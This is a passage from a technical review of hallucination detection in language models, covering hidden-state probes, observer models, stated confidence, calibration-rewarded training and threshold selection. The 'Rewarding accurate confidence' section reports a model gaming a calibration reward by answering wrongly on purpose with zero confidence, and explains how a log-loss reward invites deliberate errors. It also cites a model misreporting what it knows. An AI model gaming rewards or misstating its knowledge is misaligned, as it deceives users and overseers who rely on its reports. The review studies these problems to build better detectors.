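We can calculate the scores from this formula. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the lead is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%, so 1 − *E* is 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50. The outside reader therefore scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. The same calculation gives self-probe scores of about 0.50 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen. These estimates are consistent with the paper's chart of individual TriviaQA scores, whose axis runs from 0.50 to 0.58.

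In a second set of results, the TriviaQA scores for the same three models are about 0.53 to 0.59. These results are described in the text as coming from the best layer but labeled as averages in the table's caption. The leads are larger in this set, from 0.030 to 0.081, but a self-probe that scores 0.59 ranks a wrong answer above a right one only 59% of the time.

On all TriviaQA questions, Gemma's self-probe scored about 0.75, so most of what it detects seems to be difficulty that the models share. Another experiment in the paper supports this. When the researchers replaced each factual question with a plain list of its names and nouns, probes on the frozen model's hidden states kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing. Much of the signal thus comes from how familiar the names are, and the same names tend to be familiar to models trained on similar text.

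The disagreement subset matters most to a developer choosing which of two models to ask, because the choice makes no difference when both models are right or both are wrong. These results suggest that a self-probe helps only slightly on the remaining fifth of factual questions.

### Whether the subset is fair to outside readers

Testing only on questions where A and B disagree puts an outside reader at a disadvantage. B's hidden states partly reflect how hard a question is for models in general and partly how familiar B is with the subject. B's familiarity helps predict A's on ordinary questions, but it misleads on the disagreement subset, where A is right exactly when B is wrong. The self-probe's lead therefore reflects both any benefit from using A's own signal and the outside reader's lower accuracy from relying on B's.

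The results for Qwen3-32B suggest that this harm is real. Averaged over layers, its self-probe leads the best outside reader by a statistically significant 0.022 on TriviaQA disagreements, but the published figures imply scores of about 0.49 and 0.46. The self-probe does no better than guessing, and it leads because the outside reader does worse. In the second set of results, both scores are around 0.60, so the averages may hide a useful signal in some layers.

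The researchers select the mathematical questions in the same way, and the self-probe has no consistent lead on them. This is good evidence that selection alone doesn't produce the factual lead, but selection could still put an outside reader at a disadvantage. B's signal can mislead that reader only if B's hidden states contain such a signal, and they may not before B starts working on a mathematical problem. In that case, we would expect no consistent lead in mathematics whether or not selection inflates the lead on facts.

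The self-probes also beat the embedding model, which is a further reason to take their lead on factual questions seriously. The embedding model doesn't answer questions, so it has no record of right and wrong answers through which the selection could lower its score. The size of the lead over the two language models used as outside readers is still hard to interpret. If A's and B's signals are equally strong, roughly half of that lead comes from the selection lowering the outside reader's score.

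A probe that reads both models' hidden states would avoid the problem because it doesn't require selecting questions. Any gain from adding A's states to B's, measured over the full set of questions, would show how much A's internal state contributes. The evidence so far supports a small amount of privileged knowledge about facts, which hardly affects a detector's score on an ordinary mix of questions.

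### Checking an answer against a supplied text

An outside reader has an easier task when the large model must answer from a document, because the developer can give the reader the same document. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tested this setup in *A Single Direction of Truth*, using a separate frozen model, which they call an observer, to read the document and the text written from it. A linear probe reads the observer's hidden state at the final full stop and predicts whether the document supports the last sentence.

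Their test material was artificial. For news articles, they told a GPT-4.1 model to write some continuations that stuck to the article and others that included a plausible invented detail. The probe reached an F1 score of 0.97 to 0.99 with Gemma 2 9B as the observer. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are unsupported with the share of unsupported sentences that are flagged. Measures of word overlap scored about 0.15 lower, so the wording alone partly revealed which sentences were unsupported.

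The researchers also wrote 2,000 short stories, some of which end in a contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut. The probe scored 0.75 on these, and 0.84 with a larger observer. If half of the stories contain a contradiction, a detector that flagged every story would score 0.67, so both scores beat that baseline, but by much less than the news results suggest.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) applied the same idea to text that models had written normally. It used RAGTruth, a collection of almost 18,000 responses in which six models answered questions, summarised articles or described data from supplied documents. Human annotators had marked every unsupported phrase, and the detector had to predict whether a response contained at least one.

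The observer reads the document, the request and the response in one pass, without generating text. The researchers average its hidden states over the response's tokens at a middle layer and standardise each entry. They then keep the 512 combinations of entries that vary most and fit a linear probe to them. Since each step is linear, the detector is a weighted sum of the entries in the averaged hidden state.

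The training set had 15,090 responses, and the test set had 2,700 others. The AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, so a larger observer helped only a little. The same probe works for all six models that wrote the responses, including GPT-4, whose hidden states nobody outside OpenAI can read.

The combined score somewhat overstates how well the detector works. GPT-4 wrote unsupported content in 9% of its responses and Mistral 7B in 56%, so a detector can raise its score by recognising which model wrote the text, much as it can by recognising a hard topic. When each writer's responses were scored separately, the probe on the largest observer scored between 0.81 and 0.92, averaging 0.857. Leaving one writer out of training changed the scores by at most about 0.02, which suggests that the probe would also work on a new model of the same generation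 as these six, which all date from 2023.

In July 2025, O'Neill and colleagues published a detector that probes a separate model which did not write the response. They had described it that May in a blog post for the company Baseten. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 detector also read hidden states for statements that the model had not written. Rathmayr and colleagues nevertheless say they know of no earlier work that probes a separate model in this way. *Grounding Probes* adds human labels, ordinary responses from several models, and tests that leave out one of those models.

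The paper includes no self-probe for comparison, so it doesn't show what a developer loses by using an observer. That comparison is possible because four of the six models that wrote the responses have public weights.

### Support is different from knowledge

A high score on RAGTruth is also weak evidence that a detector can identify missing knowledge. As with SQuAD 2.0, the label depends on whether the document supports the answer. If the large model takes "Almaty" from an old guidebook to Kazakhstan, an observer trained on RAGTruth should accept the answer, regardless of what the large model knows.

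The observer judges support by comparing two texts it can see, but to detect missing knowledge from outside, it has to know the fact itself or guess from the question whether the other model knows it. The blog post *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?* (Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists gaps in world knowledge among the problems that its probe does not solve.

*Grounding Probes* also trained probes on whether answers to ordinary questions were correct, without any documents. These probes scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth, despite much larger training sets of 100,000 to 428,619 examples. They also differed from the main probes in layer and numerical precision, among other things, so the kind of label explains only part of the gap. A fairer comparison, with probes that also skipped the reduction to 512 numbers, still left a gap of 0.08 to 0.21.

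### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached the opposite conclusion about the same data. They report that all their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which they call an unsolved problem for detectors that read internal activity. But in their table, a method based on how much hidden states vary between repeated answers scored 0.78, and another method scored 0.39.

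The conflict is not one between self-probes and outside readers. People had already labelled RAGTruth's fixed responses from older models, so Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used, was very probably also reading text that it had not written. The two experiments differ in other respects:

| | Rathmayr and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the text | Four models, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Llama-3.3-70B |
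| Training responses | 15,090 | About 400 |
| Test responses | 2,700 | About 100 |
| Numbers the probe reads per response | 512 | 49,164 for DRIFT |
| Precision | 16 bits | 4 bits |
| AUROC | 0.879 to 0.894 | 0.46 for SAPLMA, 0.47 for DRIFT |

The small test set can't explain the gap. With 100 responses, about 31 of them in the smaller class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is roughly 0.06. Scores between 0.43 and 0.57 are therefore consistent with guessing, but a detector with a true AUROC of 0.88 would almost never score that low.

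Pooling explains at most part of the difference. SAPLMA reads a single token, and Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging over the whole response beat reading one token by at least 0.07 in every comparison. But DRIFT also averages over the response, and it did no better than SAPLMA.

Precision is also a weak explanation. Rathmayr and colleagues lost 0.02 to 0.16 of AUROC when they accidentally trained at one precision and tested at another. Hussain and Kantarcioglu extracted their hidden states at 4 bits throughout, so this mismatch should not have affected them. Lower precision may still degrade the hidden states, but DRIFT scored 0.91 on HaluBench with the same settings.

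The most likely cause is too little training data for the size of the input. With 49,164 numbers per response and 400 examples, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels. Rathmayr and colleagues saw this problem even with 15,090 examples. A weakly regularised probe trained on all 5,120 entries of the largest observer's hidden state ranked its training responses almost perfectly but scored only 0.80 on new ones. Reducing the input to 512 numbers raised this score to 0.89, and stronger regularisation worked about equally well.

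This explanation is an inference, and the HaluBench result counts against it, since about 400 examples were enough there. RAGTruth may need more because it mixes three tasks and because a single unsupported phrase can change the label of a long response. Training the *Grounding Probes* detector on 400 responses would show how much the amount of data matters. Until then, the larger experiment is better evidence of what an observer can do, though the smaller one suggests that a few hundred long responses may be too few to train a detector.

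### What models report about themselves

Researchers have also looked for privileged knowledge in what models write about themselves, with conflicting results. *Masked by Consensus* reviews several studies from 2025. Binder and colleagues found that models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own choices in hypothetical situations better than other models did. The advantage mostly appeared on simple tasks and did not consistently carry over to new ones. Belinda Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to explain their own internal computations did so better than other models could. Millicent Li and colleagues countered that such explanations often draw on general knowledge, and that a system can do well on the usual tests without access to the internal state it is supposed to describe.

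More recent evidence counts against the idea that a model is the best judge of whether its own answers are correct. In the 2026 version of their paper, Xiao and colleagues asked five models, with no training for the task, whether given answers were right, and ranked the answers by the probability of "yes". Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers. It scored 0.844 on Mistral 7B's answers, while Mistral itself scored 0.633.

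A small detector can also learn things from a model's hidden states that the model leaves out of its reply. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each of their four observers directly whether a response contained anything unsupported. The observers' answers scored between 0.42 and 0.73, each at least 0.166 below the probe on the same observer's hidden states. The researchers used a single untuned prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap.

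## Asking or training the large model to judge itself

A single untuned question, like the one Rathmayr and colleagues put to their observers, is a weak test of how well a large model can judge answers. Some researchers ask better questions, and others train the large model to judge its own answers, often because they doubt that frozen hidden states contain enough information for this.

### The case for self-judgement

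Training shapes a model's hidden states to predict the next token, which doesn't require them to record whether an answer is true. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* contrasts correctness with refusal, which is the model's own decision and so must be reflected in the hidden states that produce it. Correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world, and a model can answer without representing that. A detector may therefore find little information about correctness in the hidden states unless further training changes them.

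Judging an answer may also take about as much computation as producing it. To reject "Almaty" as the capital of Kazakhstan, a judge generally needs to know that the capital is Astana. A linear probe stores almost no facts, so it depends on what the frozen model has already computed.

After answering, a large model can also recall related facts, repeat a calculation or compare several of its answers, whereas a small detector can only process the numbers it receives.

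### What an untrained model can report

The self-judgement that takes the least computation is the probability the model gives its own answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Anthropic models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated, provided the models saw all the options and answered with a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

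When a question isn't multiple-choice, the probability of an answer is harder to interpret because it is split among many possible wordings. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared LLaMA and Mistral models of different strengths. The probability of the chosen letter predicted correctness better in stronger models, but the average token probability of a written answer did not. Splitting among wordings is less of a problem for short answers. On trivia, Obeso and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.94 from entropy alone.

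A researcher can also show the model its answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues used the probability of "True" as the score. Without examples in the prompt, the score was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration more than the ranking of answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models than their own, presumably because a model's own mistakes tend to look plausible to it. Showing the model five of its answers before asking about one of them helped more with short answers than with long ones.

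The model can also state its confidence as a number. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B do this after reasoning about factual questions. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token before the final answer, after the model has finished reasoning.

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
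|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA (very hard facts) | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe's calibration on SimpleQA is less impressive than it looks. The model got only 6.6% of these questions right, so a detector that gave every answer a zero probability of being correct would have had a calibration error of 0.066. On EntityQuestions, however, the probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.81.

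Xi and colleagues cite research by Kumaran (2026), which found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will commit to an answer than of whether the answer is right. If so, rescaling stated confidence would have limited value, because it mostly measures commitment. But stated confidence does contain some information about correctness, since its AUROC of 0.81 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

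Even when asked a plain yes-or-no question, a model can misreport what it knows. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but says it doesn't know when the prompt first asks whether it knows the answer. The paper describes training the model to respond consistently to the two kinds of prompt.

### When a probe beats the model's own output

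A probe can look better than the model's own judgement only because the researcher measured that judgement poorly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, from September 2026, tests this with logic problems. Qwen3 models read a list of premises and answered "YES" or "NO" to whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change.

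The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A linear probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.96, even on argument structures that were not in the probe's training data.

Most of this information was also in the model's output. Before the model picks a token, it gives every token a score. Without any training, the "YES" score minus the "NO" score had an AUROC of 0.89. But the difference was always positive, so the model always answered "YES". Suppose the differences are 6 and 5 for two valid conclusions and 3 and 2 for two invalid ones. The ranking is perfect, but the model is wrong on both invalid conclusions. If it needed a difference above 4 to answer "YES", it would get all four right. In the experiment, fitting one such threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost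 the same effect, mainly because it centred the differences on zero.

| Model size | Written answers, accuracy | With fitted threshold, accuracy | Score difference, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the score difference shrank from 0.08 to 0.01 as model size increased. The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle-sized model's, mostly because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

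These problems are artificial, and some of the invalid conclusions look implausible even without the premises. A probe that saw only the conclusion still scored 0.82. The gap may also be larger for obscure facts, where Gekhman and colleagues' probe beat every method that used only the model's output by an average of 40%.

The experiment is also relevant to the argument that only the large model can reason further. When the smallest model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy rose to 90%, which no threshold could achieve. However, this only matched the small probe, which had classified 90% of the conclusions correctly before any reasoning.

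The same paper's ant puzzle gives more support to the argument about computation. On paths too long for the model to follow without reasoning, the score difference had an AUROC of 0.54, close to the probe's 0.58. The model had not worked out the end point, so there was almost nothing for the probe to read.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported a much larger advantage for hidden states. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then ranked new candidate answers by how far their hidden states lay in that direction. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method picked the right answer to 59% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 46% for the model's own probabilities. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figures were 80% and 29%.

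The comparison put the model at a disadvantage because it scored each candidate by the average probability of its tokens, without showing the model the other options. Kadavath and colleagues had found that models need to see the options and choose a letter. The direction's advantage also disappeared when the model wrote the candidate answers itself. On TriviaQA, using the direction to choose among five of the model's answers gave 35.3% accuracy, against 36.0% for its greedy answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the change of format, since they had fitted the direction to short science answers.

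The large gain on TruthfulQA is also weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The researchers fit the direction to the data set's right and wrong answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the wording of those answers partly reveals the label. A developer who can see output scores should therefore try them with a fitted threshold before building a probe.

### Training a model to predict whether it knows

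Kadavath and colleagues also trained their models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They added a small output layer that produces a score called P(IK), for the probability that "I know". For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. They updated all the model's weights along with the new layer, whereas training a probe leaves the model's weights unchanged.

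They then tested the largest model on other tasks and repeated the experiment after training it on four tasks instead of one. The school maths problems were new to the model both times.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
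| School maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training all 52 billion parameters did not solve the problem of transfer to new tasks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' linear probes, also trained on trivia, scored 0.50 to 0.60 on the same set of maths problems. The comparison is rough because the models and labels differ, but it doesn't suggest that training the large model to judge itself offers a large advantage. Training on varied tasks helped transfer much more.

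P(IK) also transferred better as a ranking than as a probability. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always giving 50% would score 0.25. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model had a high AUROC but a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.04 after training on arithmetic. On the passages, the trivia-trained model gave nearly everything a low probability.

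P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although training had not included such articles. Hints also raised P(IK) on maths problems, but wrong hints partly misled the model.

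### Frozen features against trained ones

Kapoor and colleagues tested directly whether frozen hidden states are good enough. They used LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, along with the chat version of each. Each model answered about 20,000 questions from 16 data sets, and the researchers trained three kinds of judge on the graded answers:

- The probe is a small network that reads the frozen model's last layer after the question and proposed answer.
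- The LoRA judge has the same small network, but training also adjusts LoRA matrices inside the large model, which changes the hidden states that the network reads.
- The LoRA judge with a prompt has no separate network. The prompt asks whether the answer is correct and offers two options, and training adjusts the LoRA matrices so that the large model picks the right option.

An extra penalty kept the fine-tuned models' predictions close to the original ones. Without it, calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.30, but AUROC hardly changed.

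The test was MMLU, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open form without the options. On multiple choice, the frozen probe already beat the methods that needed no training. On open answers, good performance required LoRA, and LoRA with the prompt worked best. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked nearly as well as training on 20,000, so the large model doesn't need much training to become a better judge.

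The gap was wider when the format changed. A probe trained on multiple-choice answers did not generalize to open-ended ones, but the LoRA judge with a prompt did, and it even outperformed a probe trained on open-ended answers. The judge also worked about equally well on the social sciences, which were almost absent from its training data.

The researchers also replaced the answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original labels. A judge trained on this data can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but not whether an answer fits its question. This judge did about as well as the frozen probe and much worse than the LoRA judge trained on the real answers. Classifiers that used only sentence embeddings also matched the frozen probe. So the probe may have learned little beyond which questions are difficult, while LoRA let the judge check the answers.

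This is the best evidence that frozen hidden states are not suited to the task, but it comes from a probe that read only the last layer, and most later studies found better signals nearer the middle. Xi and colleagues' probe read a layer about 60% of the way through Qwen3-14B and stayed well calibrated on EntityQuestions, which it had not been trained on. Mrykhin and Malykh's trained prompt vectors also improved probes without changing the model's weights. Gnosis, which has 5 million parameters, is another counterexample because it judges long open answers well from a frozen model's activity.

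### A large model's computation or its self-access

Kapoor and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers. A judge based on Mistral 7B was better at ranking LLaMA-2 7B's answers than a judge based on LLaMA-2 7B itself. Mistral has no access to LLaMA's hidden states, so its advantage must come from its own knowledge and computation.

"Self-knowledge must come from the large model" can mean that judging well takes the computation of a large model, or that it takes access to the same model's internal state. Kapoor and colleagues' results support the first reading, because changing the large model's features helped a lot, but they count against the second, because another model of the same size did better.

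Kadavath and colleagues had found some evidence of self-access two years earlier. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. Each model gave slightly higher P(IK) scores to trivia questions that only it got right than to those that only the other got right. A's scores averaged 0.46 and 0.41 respectively, and B's averaged 0.48 and 0.41.

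They also trained each model to predict the other's results:

| Whose answers | Predictor built from A, AUROC | Predictor built from B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Model B | 0.846 | 0.872 |

On average, a predictor built from the model being judged leads by 0.013. Xiao and colleagues found a lead of the same size with much larger models when the predictor was given only the question, and *Masked by Consensus* found a similarly small lead with linear probes on factual questions. Self-access seems to give a real but small advantage.

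A developer with a strong model can therefore use it to judge a weaker one. This doesn't help with the strongest model, for which no better judge exists. The method also requires running a second large model, whereas a probe uses computation the answering model has already done.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

The usual way to train reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess costs the model nothing, and its stated confidence makes no difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

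*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating a confidence *q* equal to *p*. With *p* = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.20. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

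Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the penalty, a model can score perfectly by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that this happened to a 3-billion-parameter model trained with only the penalty. Its accuracy fell to almost zero, while its calibration error was 0.005.

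The form of the penalty also matters, because the logarithmic loss that researchers often use to train probes can give the model an incentive to be wrong on purpose. With this loss, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA that supplies eight paragraphs with each question, sometimes without the ones needed to answer it. They compared RLCR with several ways of judging the answers of a model trained on the usual reward:

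| Source of confidence | HotpotQA, AUROC | HotpotQA, calibration error | Six other data sets, AUROC | Six other data sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Usual reward, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Usual reward, second fine-tuned 7B model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
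| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR did better than the frozen probe on every measure, and better than a separate judge as large as the model itself. This is good evidence that the large model can learn to report its confidence. However, the probe read only the last layer, as in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment, and its AUROC of 0.55 is far below what other researchers get from middle layers. On HotpotQA, much of the uncertainty also comes from paragraphs missing from the supplied text rather than from gaps in what the model remembers. RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 on other data sets is still large.

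The experiment also tested whether reasoning about uncertainty helps. Leaving out the written analysis raised RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained on the usual reward for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A large model can therefore improve its judgement by reasoning about its uncertainty, but mostly after training has taught it to state accurate confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of training by also using the confidence a model states partway through its reasoning.

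Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, train the model's token probabilities instead of its statements. Their loss pushes the model to spread its probabilities when its most likely token is wrong and to concentrate them when that token is right. For LLaMA-2 7B on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied texts, training with this loss raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.75 to 0.77, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.69.

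They report 0.73 for Kapoor and colleagues' method, but the comparison is not quite fair because that method trains the model to answer a separate question about correctness rather than to improve the probabilities that semantic entropy relies on.

### Teaching the model to state the probe's score

Xi and colleagues combine the two approaches by using a probe to train the large model. They sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA question, and every response included reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence. The probe scored each response, and a program replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score. In one example, Qwen3-14B named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe gave York 0.665, so the program changed 85 to 66 and left the rest of the text unchanged.

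A second language model then selected responses whose wording matched the new number, so that "definitely true" would not appear beside a confidence of 35. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of the model on these responses. The resulting model states its confidence in ordinary text, so users don't need access to its hidden states.

The calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average across the other three data sets. A variant that gives all responses to a question the same average score reduced that average to 0.099. The original probe averages 0.056 on those three data sets, so the model learned to report most, but not all, of what the probe detects.

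Training the model on the share of sampled answers that were right for each question left it worse calibrated than training it on the probe's scores, even though the shares were more accurate targets. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to report the probe's score because that score reflects only what the hidden states contain. The share of right answers also varies in ways the hidden states don't reflect, and they suggest the model can only memorise that variation.

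The method inherits the probe's weaknesses, such as failing to detect wrong answers that the model gives consistently. The probe is also better at identifying which questions the model can answer than which of its answers to a question is right. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B, and choosing the highest-scoring answer worked about as well as majority voting.

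*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise compares probes with stated confidence, before and after the model solves a problem. Its probes read the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asks for the model's confidence. The question may lead the model to compute something relevant, which the probe can use without changing the model's weights. Larger, non-linear probes did no better than linear ones.

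### The price of changing the model

Training the large model to judge itself can change its answers. RLCR's accuracy was slightly lower than the usual reward's on HotpotQA (62.1% compared with 63.0%) and slightly higher on the other data sets. For one version trained on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the usual reward. A developer therefore has to retest the model's answers after such training, as well as its confidence.

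RLCR also makes responses longer, with an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA question compared with 92 under the usual reward. Without the uncertainty analysis, the average was 113, but the model was somewhat less well calibrated.

Kapoor and colleagues avoid changing the answers by using the original model to answer the question and a version with LoRA to judge the answer. The system then has to switch weights and process the question and answer again, because the hidden states from the first pass came from the original weights. Each training run took one to three GPU days, whereas a linear probe trains on saved hidden states in seconds.

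Developers have to repeat this work for each new version of the large model. A probe on a frozen model also needs retraining when the model changes, and it usually needs new graded answers. Xi and colleagues' method requires a new probe, new sampled responses and another round of fine-tuning for each model. RLCR requires repeating the reinforcement learning, with new answers generated and graded throughout.

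## Setting a threshold and measuring reliability in use

To use a detector's score, someone must set a threshold for holding back answers. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a system in use usually has just one. The number of mistakes the detector makes at that threshold depends partly on how often the large model is wrong.

### One detector at two error rates

Suppose a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones at its chosen threshold. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.87, as high as that of many published detectors. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers.

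| | 100 of 1,000 answers wrong | 500 of 1,000 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 70 | 350 |
| Right answers flagged | 135 | 75 |
| Share of flags that are right | 34% | 82% |
| Answers let through | 795 | 575 |
| Wrong answers among those let through | 30 (3.8%) | 150 (26%) |

When the large model is usually right, two thirds of the 205 flags are false alarms, but users see few mistakes. When it is wrong half the time, most flags are justified, yet a quarter of the answers that get through are wrong. The AUROC is the same in both cases. If *e* is the large model's error rate, the share of flags that are right is

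0.70*e* / (0.70*e* + 0.15(1 − *e*))

The error rate also depends on whether the detector scores whole responses or single tokens. In the RAGTruth test set, 943 of the 2,700 responses contain unsupported text, but only 4.16% of the tokens are unsupported, according to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026). If the detector above scored single tokens and had the same two rates, 17% of its flags would be right. It would also flag about 19 tokens in a fully supported response of average length.

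A developer needs to know how often the large model is wrong on the questions users actually ask. Grading 300 randomly chosen answers would measure an error rate of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points.

### Answering more or erring less

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the first column of the table, the detector lowers coverage from 100% to 79.5% and risk from 10% to 3.8%. A stricter threshold would normally lower both further. Researchers often plot risk against coverage for every threshold and report the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. Unlike AUROC, this area shrinks when the large model makes fewer mistakes, so it compares detectors fairly only if they score the same answers.

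*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to decline questions picked out by a measure of doubt that needs no graded answers. The area under the curve was 7% to 28% lower than for a model that does not select what to answer. The study found no clear difference in errors between this method and one that used labels, but it compared them at a coverage of about 15% to 50%, where the models declined at least half of the questions.

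They also declined about seven questions that they would have got wrong for every one they would have got right. Such ratios mean little without the error rate. At an error rate of 10%, the detector in the table flags about two right answers for every wrong one, but if the large model got 60% of its answers wrong, the same detector would also flag about seven wrong answers for every right one.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

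Let *W* be the cost of showing a wrong answer and *H* the cost of holding back a right one. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, showing it costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average and holding it back costs *pH*. The system should therefore show the answer when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

The threshold is 0.9 if a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad.

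The costs also determine whether a detector is worth using at a given threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a missed error and a false alarm each have a cost of 1. The detector in the table misses 30 errors and raises 135 false alarms, for a total cost of 165, while showing every answer would cost 100. The detector becomes worthwhile once a missed error costs about 1.9 times as much as a false alarm. If 500 of the answers are wrong, it is worthwhile even when a missed error costs only a quarter as much as a false alarm.

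The formula works only if *p* is accurate. In *HalluScan* (2026), a method with an AUROC of 0.64 had a calibration error of 0.37, so a threshold taken from the formula could be far off. It is safer to try many thresholds on graded answers that the detector has not seen, add up the harm from the detector's mistakes at each one, and keep the threshold with the lowest total.

*HALP* (2026) gives thresholds for different uses of models that answer questions about images. For safety-critical uses, it recommends flagging any question with a hallucination score above a threshold of 0.1 to 0.2, which catches up to 80% of hallucinations. To balance missed hallucinations against false flags, it recommends a threshold of 0.2 to 0.4. This catches 57% to 71% of hallucinations, and 48% to 57% of the flags are correct.

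### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold that limits how often one kind of mistake occurs, whatever the detector's design. Suppose a developer wants to miss at most 10% of wrong answers. They collect 99 wrong answers that the detector did not train on, sort them by error score and set the threshold at the tenth lowest. If no scores are tied, a new wrong answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold.

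*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a detector that looks for a hidden signal in generated text. The detector's threshold is the highest of 512 scores recorded when no signal was present. Another score recorded without a signal has at most a 1/513 chance of exceeding that threshold. The paper limits this guarantee to its own evaluation setting.
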